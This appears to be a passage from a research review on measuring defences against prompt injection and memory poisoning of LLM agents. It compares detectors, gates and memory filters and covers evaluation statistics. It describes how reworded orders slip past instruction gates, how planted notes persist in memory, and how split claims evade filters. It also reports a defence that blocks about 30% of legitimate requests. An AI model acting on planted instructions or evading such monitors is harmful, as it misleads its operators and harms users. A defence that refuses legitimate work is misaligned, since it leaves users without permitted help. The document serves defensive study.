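Running a scenario again adds little evidence if the model does nearly the same thing each time. In one of Leong's experiments, each group of 40 runs used only 18 scenarios, with the model's randomness set to zero. A standard formula estimates how many independent runs such a test is worth:

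effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of runs, and m is the average number of runs per scenario, weighted toward scenarios with more runs. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are independent and 1 if they always have the same result.

The 141 successful attacks without a retrieval pattern, from the first section, came from nine scenarios with 30, 30, 30, 28, 14, 4, 3, 1 and 1 successes. For these, m is 26.3. The upper limit on the pattern's true rate then depends heavily on ρ:

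| ρ | Effective number of runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 2.65% |
| 0.1 | 39.9 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 19.3 | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 27.1% |
| 1 | 5.4 | 41.7% |

The data can't show which value of ρ is right, because every result was zero. The limit of 29.9% given earlier counts each of the nine scenarios once. The limit in the last row is higher because four scenarios supplied 118 of the 141 successes.

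Scenarios can also be duplicates of each other. Leong labelled 36 scenarios in this experiment, varying the subject, the wording and how similar the planted text was to the task. But the program that wrote the planted text did not use the similarity setting, so there were only 12 different texts, each under three labels. In a test of harmless tasks, the 36 labels covered only two different set-ups. The agent had consulted its memory before sending an email in 53 of 60 sessions, or 88%. The confidence interval for that rate was 77% to 97% when calculated with 36 scenarios, but 26% to 99% with two.

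Separate papers may not be independent evidence either. Leong's classifier and the earlier *Injection-Execution Dissociation* use the same 2,520 attack runs and the same scoring program. Leong warns that a fault in the runs or the program would affect both papers.

### Classifiers that memorise their test cases

Researchers often test a classifier by cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The method works poorly if different parts contain copies of the same cases.

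Leong's runs contained so few distinct combinations of features that 2,517 of the 2,520 had an exact match in the training data. When Leong kept every copy of a combination out of the training data before testing on it, accuracy fell to 76.2%. Calling every run a successful attack would have given the same accuracy.

A better test keeps out of the training data whatever will be new in real use, such as a model, a scenario or a kind of attack. In one such test, Leong trained the classifier without any runs in which a defence had removed the memory lookup tool, then tested it on those runs. It flagged all 40 successful attacks, but also 200 of the 320 failed ones. Its AUC was 0.438, which is worse than chance.

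### Registering a test in advance

To register a test, researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect the data. The plan states their predictions, how they will measure the results and what will count as a success. Others can then tell if the researchers change the standard after seeing the results. Leong's published files include 14 such plans.

Later audits found several faults by comparing the experiments with these plans. One plan required two versions of an experiment to use the same prompt, but the software added a hint to search memory in one version. An automatic check missed this because it compared the scenario descriptions, not the final prompts. The hint made lookups more likely in that version, so finding them there was less impressive.

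The same plan required at least ten scenarios with successful attacks in each version. Leong originally counted 13 and 19, but removing duplicates left six and seven. Before collecting more data, Leong registered a commitment to leave the finding unconfirmed if either version still had fewer than ten after 360 runs. One version reached ten and the other nine, so the finding remained unconfirmed.

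Registration also limited what Leong could claim from favourable results. The target in the plans was to show that successful attacks without a prior lookup occur at most 10% of the time. Even with no exceptions observed, this requires 35 scenarios, and the largest experiment had 33. Two experiments combined had 35 scenarios and gave an upper limit of 9.9%, but Leong doesn't count this as meeting the target because the plans set it for each experiment separately.

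In another plan, Leong predicted that false alarms would increase with the number of facts in memory. Instead, the rate rose from 0% with no facts to 57.6% with one, then fell to 54.9% with three and 52.2% with five.

A registered plan can still be badly designed. The plan with the ten-scenario minimum also required an upper limit of 20%. Meeting that limit would have taken 16 scenarios, but the experiment had only 12 distinct ones. Registering an experiment also doesn't cover every later analysis of its data. None of the 14 plans covers how Leong trained the classifier or tested it on held-out models, so the paper now labels its AUC and its results on those models exploratory. Giovanny and colleagues use the same label for their tests of reworded orders, which they added after registering the original study.

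Researchers also have to keep their data. Leong withdrew a claim that the classifier had detected 365 of 405 attacks on newer models, because the published files contained neither the results nor a program that could reproduce them.

### Scores for tracing and repair

An alarm concerns a whole session, while a tracer has to identify particular items. Suppose an agent's memory contains 1,000 notes, ten of them planted, and a tracer flags 20 notes, including eight planted ones:

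- Precision is the share of flagged notes that are planted: 8/20, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of planted notes that the tracer flags: 8/10, or 80%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.53.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless notes that the tracer flags: 12/990, or 1.2%.

The false-positive rate is low even though most of the flagged notes are harmless. Precision is therefore more useful to someone who has to decide whether to delete the flagged notes.

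A good tracing score doesn't guarantee a successful repair. If the ten planted notes are copies of one instruction, the two that remain may be enough to cause the harm, despite a recall of 80%. But if an attack needs several pieces, deleting a single note can stop it. The direct test is to repeat the attacked tasks and compare the attack success rate before and after the deletion. Deleting the same number of random items provides a control, as in the MemAudit and *Follow the Gradient* experiments. The tester should also repeat the tasks several sessions later, in case the system has made new copies from a note that survived.

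A repair score should also account for what the system has lost. Here it lost 12 harmless notes, but the count alone is a poor measure of the damage, because one of them might be the only record of a supplier's real address. A better measure is how well the agent does on ordinary tasks before and after the repair, including tasks that depend on notes about the same subject. The MemAudit tests did not include this measure.

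### Time from compromise to detection

Dwell time is the security term for how long an intruder goes unnoticed. For an AI system, it runs from when the hostile content enters storage or the weights until the first alarm. It includes the wait before the first harmful act and any period in which the detector misses harmful acts. Counting sessions and harmful acts is often more useful than counting days, because a busy agent can do more damage in an hour than a rarely used one can in a month.

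A simple model shows how these quantities are related. If the agent carries out the planted instruction in a share h of its sessions, and the detector catches a share d of those acts, then on average

sessions until the first alarm = 1 / (h · d)

harmful acts missed before it = (1 − d) / d

In *MemoryDojo*, an agent using A-MEM acted on the attacker's objective in 21% of later sessions. A detector that caught 90% of these acts would raise its first alarm after about five sessions and would miss an average of 0.1 harmful acts before then. If the agent acted on that objective in only 1% of sessions, the first alarm would come after about 111 sessions, but the average number of missed acts would be the same.

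In the model, each act has the same chance of detection. In practice, a detector that misses an act once will probably miss it again, so some compromises could last far longer than the average suggests. Compromises that the detector never finds have no detection time, and leaving them out makes the average too short. A tester can avoid this by reporting the share of all compromises found within, say, 1, 10 and 100 sessions.

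Many experiments aren't set up to measure this delay. In Leong's main experiment, the harmful act could come only in the fourth session, and the classifier used only that session's log. AgentShield checks tool calls before they run, so a correct alarm comes before the harm. But its tests placed the attack and the harmful act in the same run, so they don't show how long a planted note could stay in memory before causing harm. Researchers could measure the delay just by adding a detector to the long sequences in *MemoryDojo*, because they know when the hostile text arrives and can check each later session for harm.

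### Automated judges

Researchers often use a language model to judge thousands of responses, for example to decide whether a response accepted a false claim. If the true rate is p, and the judge recognises a share s of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose a judge recognises 95% of successful attacks and mistakes 5% of failed attacks for successes. If the true attack success rate is 50%, the measured rate is also 50% because the errors cancel out. But if the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the apparent successes are the judge's mistakes. The judge's results can show that a defence greatly reduced the attack success rate, but not whether the remaining rate is 1% or 3%.

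High agreement with people can also mislead. If only 5% of the responses in a sample accept the false claim, a judge that always answers "no" would agree with a careful person 95% of the time. A study should therefore report s and f separately and include enough harmful responses to estimate s.

The judge may also share the detector's weaknesses. If both are language models and the same hostile text misleads them, the judge will count a missed attack as harmless, and the detector will look better than it is. Using a simple program to check what happened, such as who received the email, avoids this problem where it is possible, although Leong's scoring errors show that such programs need checking too.

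### When nobody knows the answers

In deployment, an operator can investigate the alarms and calculate what share are real. The detection rate is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the compromises the detector missed.

Reviewing a random sample of sessions without an alarm helps only if missed compromises are fairly common. If a person reviews 300 such sessions and finds nothing, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of missed compromises. But if one session in 1,000 contains a successful attack and the detector catches half of them, a reviewer would have to check an average of about 2,000 sessions to find one missed attack. The reviewer may also be unable to recognise the attack from the session alone if a note planted by the attacker looks like an ordinary fact.

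An operator can get a more direct estimate by planting harmless test instructions and checking whether the detector finds them. For example, the operator might plant a note with an instruction for the agent to send a dummy invoice to an address the operator controls. The results apply only to attacks that resemble the tests, but they can reveal that a detector has stopped working. In one experiment, Leong's classifier caught none of 38 successful attacks because the memory tool had a different name from the one in the training data. After Leong matched the names, it caught 33. An operator who relied on the alarm count might have concluded that there were no attacks.

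## Input-side defences and detectors compared on the same tests

Most developers test their defences on their own attacks, so an operator can't choose between a filter and a detector by comparing their published rates. Three studies come closer to a fair comparison by running several defences on the same cases.

### Seven defences on the same conversations

Giovanny and colleagues ran 3,249 sessions and used 920 of them to compare seven defences directly. Three protect the stored history: a plain digest, signed changes and a ledger. The other four are older input-side defences: delimiters, repeating the user's request after the data, a warning in the prompt and a known-answer check.

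Each defence was tested on 60 sessions in which the software rewrote the model's earlier answer, and 60 in which the current prompt instructed the model to accept a false claim. Each input-side defence was also tested on 20 harmless sessions.

| Defence | History rewrites flagged | Override instructions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digest, signed changes or ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
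| Delimiters | 10% | 100% | 45% |
| Repeated request | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Warning in the prompt | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Known-answer check | 10% | 100% | 50% |

The pattern matches the coverage theorem. An order in the current prompt doesn't change the stored history, so its digest stays the same. The input-side defences don't compare the history with an earlier version.

The input-side defences flagged harmless sessions more often than sessions with a rewritten history, so their alarms were misleading as a sign of history rewrites. Counting alarms at any point in a session, they flagged 33 of 80 harmless sessions (41%) and 71 of 240 sessions with a rewritten history (30%).

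The false-positive rates are imprecise because each comes from only 20 sessions. The 45% for delimiters, for example, has a confidence interval of 26% to 66%. The rates may also be a poor guide to the original defences. Delimiters, repeated requests and warnings only change the prompt, so they normally raise no alarms. In this test, the alarms came from filters that looked for phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also occur in harmless conversations. The identical detection rates suggest that the four filters were very similar. An operator who adds delimiters to a prompt shouldn't expect to lose a third of harmless sessions.

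The alarms also had little effect on the model. Giovanny and colleagues measured misdirection, which is how often the model abandoned its task for the attacker's. Under override instructions, misdirection was 88% to 97% with the input-side defences, which had flagged every instruction, and 98% to 100% with the digest methods, which had flagged none. The software recorded the alarms but let the sessions continue. Full detection went with almost no misdirection only for the history rewrites, not in general as the paper claims. For those rewrites, misdirection was at most 5% even with the defences that missed nine in ten.

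### Gates that check where an instruction came from

In a later extension, Giovanny and colleagues tested two gates that accept instructions only from an authenticated system channel. One removes the formatting that makes a text look like a system instruction and passes on the rest as data. The other refuses any block of outside content presented as an instruction. For comparison, they also tested a simple filter that refuses every message containing certain patterns.

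All three worked against the original override instructions. The model accepted the false claim in 2.4% of turns with the simple filter and in at most 1.2% with either gate. But the simple filter raised false alarms on 8 of 20 ordinary harmless sessions and on all 20 harmless sessions whose wording resembled an order. Neither gate flagged any of these 40 sessions, although by the 3/n rule the true false-alarm rate could still be up to 7.5%.

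The gates stopped working when the researchers reworded the orders. Gemini then accepted the false claim in 47.7% to 49.5% of turns with a gate and 48.6% without one. The gates are meant to check who delivered an instruction, but they apparently do so only if the wording already looks like an order.

Rewording also weakened the attack. Without a defence, the original orders worked in 94.0% of turns on Gemini, about twice the rate of the reworded ones. A gate may therefore reduce an informed attacker's success, even though it detects none of the reworded orders.

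The language-model guard described earlier, which flagged 103 of 220 turns, had a different weakness. The software removed the order from each flagged turn, but the model still accepted the false claim in 13 of them, compared with 25 of the 117 turns the guard missed.

In a small test with published PoisonedRAG texts, 7 of 10 attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with digest, provenance and instruction checks together. The digest check alone didn't stop the attacks because the texts arrived as new content. The provenance check flagged the texts because they had no provenance record, so an attacker who edited a page that the system already trusted might have passed this check.

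### AgentShield against spotlighting and classifiers

Rassul and Rashid compared AgentShield with two kinds of input-side defence. The delimiter version of spotlighting raised attack success on GPT-4o-mini and made no difference on DeepSeek-V3. It appeared to help on Llama 3.3, but the numbers were small, with successful attacks falling from about nine to one. No attacks succeeded on GPT-5-mini with or without spotlighting, so that model provides no evidence either way.

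In a further 160 runs on GPT-4o-mini, spotlighting and AgentShield together raised an alarm in 71.9% of attacks. Spotlighting alone scored 0% because it can't raise alarms. The paper gives no result for AgentShield alone on these runs, so the test doesn't show whether adding spotlighting improved detection.

The paper also states that both input classifiers failed outside English by flagging nearly everything. The earlier figures show this only for Protect AI's classifier. Prompt-Guard-2 instead missed nearly all the attacks, both in English and in other languages.

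The table gives AgentShield a 0% false-positive rate in Kurdish and Arabic, but the false-positive test that Rassul and Rashid describe used AgentDojo's standard tasks, which are in English. The traps don't depend on language, so a low rate in other languages is plausible. But an agent might use its tools differently when it works in Kurdish, and only harmless runs in Kurdish could rule that out.

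### What filters on memory writes cost

Gao and colleagues compared filters that check a note when an agent saves it. Their best combination reduced attack success from 62.6% to 10.7%, and the agents still did ordinary tasks almost as well as before.

That second result is weaker than it looks because the test software stored the harmless background notes without passing them through the consistency check or the filter for unusual notes, both of which are part of the combination. The score on ordinary tasks therefore doesn't reflect how many harmless notes those two filters would reject. For filters with an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of a separate set of harmless notes, a false-positive rate of about 15%.

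The threshold may also explain part of the difference between the PromptGuard results. Gao and colleagues rejected any note that scored above about 0.25, and attack success fell by more than half. In Rassul and Rashid's test, the later version flagged no harmless text and almost no attacks, which suggests a much higher threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more attacks will also reject more harmless notes.

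Two other results show why attack success rate alone isn't enough to rank filters. A control that rejected every new note allowed only 3.7% of attacks to succeed, which is better than the best combination, but the agents got only 2.2% of tasks right when they depended on a legitimate new note. Another filter, which rejected notes with statistically unusual wording, reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks from 94.4% to 61.3%, while 58.6% of attacks still succeeded.

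Removing the planted notes afterwards worked better than any filter, at least for someone who knew which notes they were. In cases where planted notes had got into memory and the system had retrieved them, Gao and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

| Planted content | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Single false entry | 37.4% | 1.1% |
| Split across several entries | 86.2% | 1.8% |
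| Dormant instruction | 53.9% | 3.0% |

These rates are the best that a perfect tracer could achieve on these cases. A real tracer would do worse because it has to find the notes first.

### Evidence, timing, cost and gaps

The main approaches differ in the evidence they use, and that largely determines what they miss:

| Approach | Evidence it uses | When it acts | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
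| Input classifier | Wording of incoming text | Before the main model reads the text | False alarms, which vary by language | New wording, and false facts without an instruction |
| Spotlighting | Which text is untrusted | While the model reads the text | Little computation with delimiters | Gives no sign when it fails |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Origin of each value | Before a tool call runs | Fewer completed tasks and a redesigned agent | Forged user turns, and harm outside the policy |
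| Digest check | Stored text and its earlier digest | Before the model reads the history | Safe storage for digests and clean copies | Text that entered by the normal route |
| Filter on memory writes | A new note, its source and existing notes | When the agent saves the note | Lost harmless notes | Notes that become harmful only later or together |
| TraceAegis | Usual order of tool calls | When it has a sequence to check | Records of past sessions | Attacks that keep the usual order |
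| MELON | Tool calls with and without the user's request | Before a tool call runs | Twice the computation and a 9.28% false-positive rate | Harm through written replies |
| AgentShield | Tool names and the values passed to them | Before a tool call runs | Upkeep of the approved list | Approved tools used with approved recipients |
| Tracers and replay tests | Effect or content of individual stored texts | After a known harmful output | Extra model runs | Harm that nobody notices |

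Several detectors can block an action as well as report it. MELON and AgentShield examine each proposed tool call before it runs. A digest check acts earlier, because the application can discard a changed history before the model reads it. A probe on the model's activations could also raise an alarm before the agent acts.

TraceAegis could block a call only if the operator delayed the call while the detector checked the sequence so far. Tracers and MemAudit start from harm that has already happened, so they can only prevent it from happening again.

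A false alarm is more disruptive when the detector blocks calls than when it only alerts a reviewer, because a blocked call interrupts the user's work. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate might be useful for choosing which sessions to review and still be too disruptive to use for blocking payments.

### A filter followed by a detector

An operator can use both a filter and a detector, but the benefit depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. The filter stops 80% of them, and every attempt that passes it succeeds. Tested without the filter, the detector raises an alarm for 90% of the attacks. The number of successful attacks that nobody notices is

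unnoticed = attempts × P(passes the filter) × P(no alarm | passes the filter)

If the filter and the detector fail independently, the detector still catches 90% of the 200 attacks that pass the filter. This leaves 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 attacks unnoticed.

Now suppose that 100 of the attempts use ordinary wording, approved tools and approved recipients, and that both defences miss all of them. The filter stops 800 of the other 900, and the detector can catch all 900. Tested separately, the filter still stops 80% of the attempts and the detector still catches 90%, but together they do much worse:

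| | Independent failures | Coinciding failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the filter | 800 | 800 |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 200 |
| Successful attacks with an alarm | 180 | 100 |
| Successful attacks without an alarm | 20 | 100 |

The detector's catch rate among successful attacks falls from 90% to 50%. An operator who knows only the two separate rates can't tell how many attacks go unnoticed, because the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. It would be zero if the detector caught every attack the filter missed. To find the actual number, the operator has to measure the detector on attacks that have already passed the filter.

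Using both defences also increases false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions and the detector independently flags 1%, about 3% of harmless sessions get at least one alarm.

In the comparison by Giovanny and colleagues, digests and input-side filters had opposite strengths, so using both would have flagged every history rewrite and every override instruction. But all three checks missed every claim that the researchers had split into harmless pieces.

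The results of Gao and colleagues allow a more direct check, because their best combination consists of three defences that they also tested separately: the consistency check, the filter for unusual notes and the ranking by source. If these failed independently, each would let through the same fraction of attacks with or without the others. For split entries, attack success was 51.7% with no defence and 17.0%, 22.5% and 20.4% with each of the three alone. Independence would therefore predict

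51.7% × (17.0 / 51.7) × (22.5 / 51.7) × (20.4 / 51.7) = 2.9%

The same calculation for the other kinds of planted content gives:

| Planted content | Predicted if failures are independent | Measured with all three defences |
|---|---|---|
| Single false entry | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Split across several entries | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| Dormant instruction | 18.3% | 14.2% |

Assuming independence works reasonably well for single entries, and the combination did somewhat better than predicted on dormant instructions. For split entries, the measured rate was four times the prediction, possibly because the consistency check and the filter for unusual notes both respond to unfamiliar web and email addresses and so may stop many of the same attacks. Some split attacks may also be so fragile that any one of the defences stops them, while others get past all three.

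### Whether to prioritise prevention or detection

Rassul and Rashid argue that researchers have put too much emphasis on prevention. If an attack gets past a preventive defence, the operator receives no warning. A planted note can then stay in memory, and the attacker can use the same method again. Rassul and Rashid overstate how neglected detection is when they claim that existing defences all aim to prevent attacks, since their own review covers the detectors MELON, PromptArmor and TraceAegis. They present AgentShield as an addition to prevention.

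Prevention can also disrupt legitimate work. Rassul and Rashid report that Task Shield, a defence that checks whether an agent is still working on the user's task, lets through only about 2% of attacks but blocks about 30% of legitimate requests. An alarm that doesn't stop the agent lets those requests proceed, though someone has to investigate the alarm.

The argument for putting prevention first is that many harmful acts can't be undone. An operator who learns that the agent has emailed a confidential file can't get the file back, and a bank may be unable to reverse a transfer. Waiting also makes the cleanup harder. As Yang and colleagues point out, an agent that acts on planted text may then write new observations into memory, so there may be more to remove if the alarm comes weeks later.

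A late alarm is more useful if the attack would otherwise have continued. If an attacker wants one large transfer, an alarm afterwards helps only with recovering the money. A planted note about invoices can cause harm repeatedly. At the 21% rate measured for A-MEM, an agent would misdirect about 21 invoices in 100 later sessions. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of catching each misdirected invoice just after it happens, and the operator then removes the note and any copies. The average loss would be about 1.1 invoices (1 / 0.9) instead of 21.

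Defences and detectors also overlap, because a check that runs before each tool call can both block the call and report it. For payments and other irreversible actions, such a check is far more useful than a later alarm. Detectors that run afterwards are more useful for persistent compromises and for harm that no rule about tool calls covers.

The available tests can't show how an operator should divide a limited budget between input-side defences and detectors. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* points out that AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure an attack's effect in the same session in which the agent reads the hostile text. AgentShield's comparison with spotlighting used AgentDojo, so it couldn't measure harm in later sessions. The memory tests by Gao and colleagues separate the planting of a note from the harmful response, but they compare filters and don't include a monitor of the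 agent's actions. Answering the budget question would require running both kinds of defence over the same long sequence of sessions and counting the harmful acts, the blocked legitimate tasks and the planted notes that remain.
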